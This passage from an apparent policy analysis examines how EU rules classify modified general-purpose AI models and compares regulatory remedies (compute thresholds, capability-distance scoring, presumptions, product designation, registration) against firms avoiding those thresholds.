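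A relative limit makes sense because the compute needed to train a model on a given amount of new data is roughly proportional to the model's size. The choice of a third has less support. The Commission expects a change that large to alter a model significantly, but it cites no experiments in its guidelines, and Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute needed for the smallest detectable improvement at less than half that amount. The rule also does little to address dangerous changes that take little compute. A firm could train a model to give much better advice on making a toxin while using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls its criterion indicative, so it could still argue that such a change is significant, but the firm would have had little warning.

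#### Judging by changed behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring how much a modification changes a model's abilities. Its method would score the original and the modified model in four areas of ability, then add up the sizes of the differences. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 5 and the modified model scores 3, 5, 3 and 4, the distance between them is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A modified model whose distance exceeded a set limit would count as new.

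The measure adds up the differences so that successive changes in the same direction also accumulate. A firm could not escape the limit by splitting one large modification into several small ones, as long as testers always compared the result with the original.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question. Their agreement score is 1 if both models always make the same choice with certainty and 0 if they agree no more than two unrelated models would. This method detects narrow changes better, but the result depends heavily on which questions are asked. For general-purpose models, they prefer comparing ability levels because these reflect broad changes.

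Neither method specifies a limit, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers. They suggest experiments to test how well proxies that are easier to measure, such as the compute or data used in fine-tuning, predict changes in behaviour. The Commission adopted the one-third rule, a proxy of this kind, before anyone had run such experiments.

As with an index of test scores, a firm would learn its category only after doing the work. Testing also costs more than adding up chip-hours, which matters when tens of thousands of modified models exist. Ability scores would also miss some dangerous changes. For example, a model that has lost its safety training may have the same knowledge as before but answer more questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the measurement of such tendencies to future work.

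### Comparing the remedies

Legislators and regulators have tried several ways to prevent avoidance or respond to it. Each makes the rules somewhat less predictable for firms and takes up some of the authority's staff time.

| Remedy | Example | Predictability for firms | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the measure | US chip limits of 2023 | Poor, since a lawful product can lose its market | A few experts for each revision |
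| Count inputs cumulatively | The EU's compute count | Good, except for firms that modify other companies' models | Few, unless the authority checks the figures |
| Presume, with a right to contest | The EU's 10^25 threshold | Good, though a contest takes time | Grows with the number of contests |
| Designate single products | The Commission's power over models below 10^25 | Poor until the authority decides | High for each product |
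| Register claimed exemptions | Article 6(3) for high-risk systems | Good | Few to keep the register, more to check it |

Regulators can change a measure with little disruption before companies design products for it. The Commission's first draft on general-purpose models suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final version raised it to 10^23 within three months. A change can be expensive once factories are running, as Nvidia's losses on the H20 show. Frequent changes may also be less effective than they look, because a chip designer can respond faster than a government department. Nvidia took about a month to announce a chip that met the 2022 limits, and the department took a year to restrict it.

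Cumulative counting closes the gap for fine-tuning and partly closes it for expansion, but it raises new questions about what to count. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data only if the data are private, so on a literal reading, a developer just above the threshold could fall below it by publishing its data. Publication would give outsiders something useful but would not make the model safer.

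A presumption requires the provider, which has the evidence, to prove an exception. The Commission still has to examine each case, and before it rejects a provider's arguments it must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. If 20 providers a year contested the presumption and each case took two months of staff time, the Commission would need about three full-time officials, or roughly a tenth of the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit. That seems manageable, but the number of contests could rise quickly if the threshold stays at 10^25 while ordinary models grow past it.

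Deciding product by product is the most flexible remedy and the hardest to staff. The American chip licences are the best available evidence of the staffing problem, since the government took more than half a year to consider only 21 applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the responsible bureau pressed staff to speed up approvals. Pressure can influence decisions on individual cases more easily than it can change a published threshold. But a regulator that could not designate individual products would have to wait for a new rule each time a product like the A800 appeared.

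Registration does not stop providers from avoiding stricter rules, but it helps the authority find the products to check. The EU requires it from providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption, but a developer that keeps a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to report how close it came to the threshold. The Commission could ask developers within, say, a factor of three of the threshold to file their compute estimates. The register would probably be short, since Epoch AI found only 22 models that it placed below the threshold but could not confidently say were below it. It would also provide the first reliable data on whether developers stop just below the threshold.
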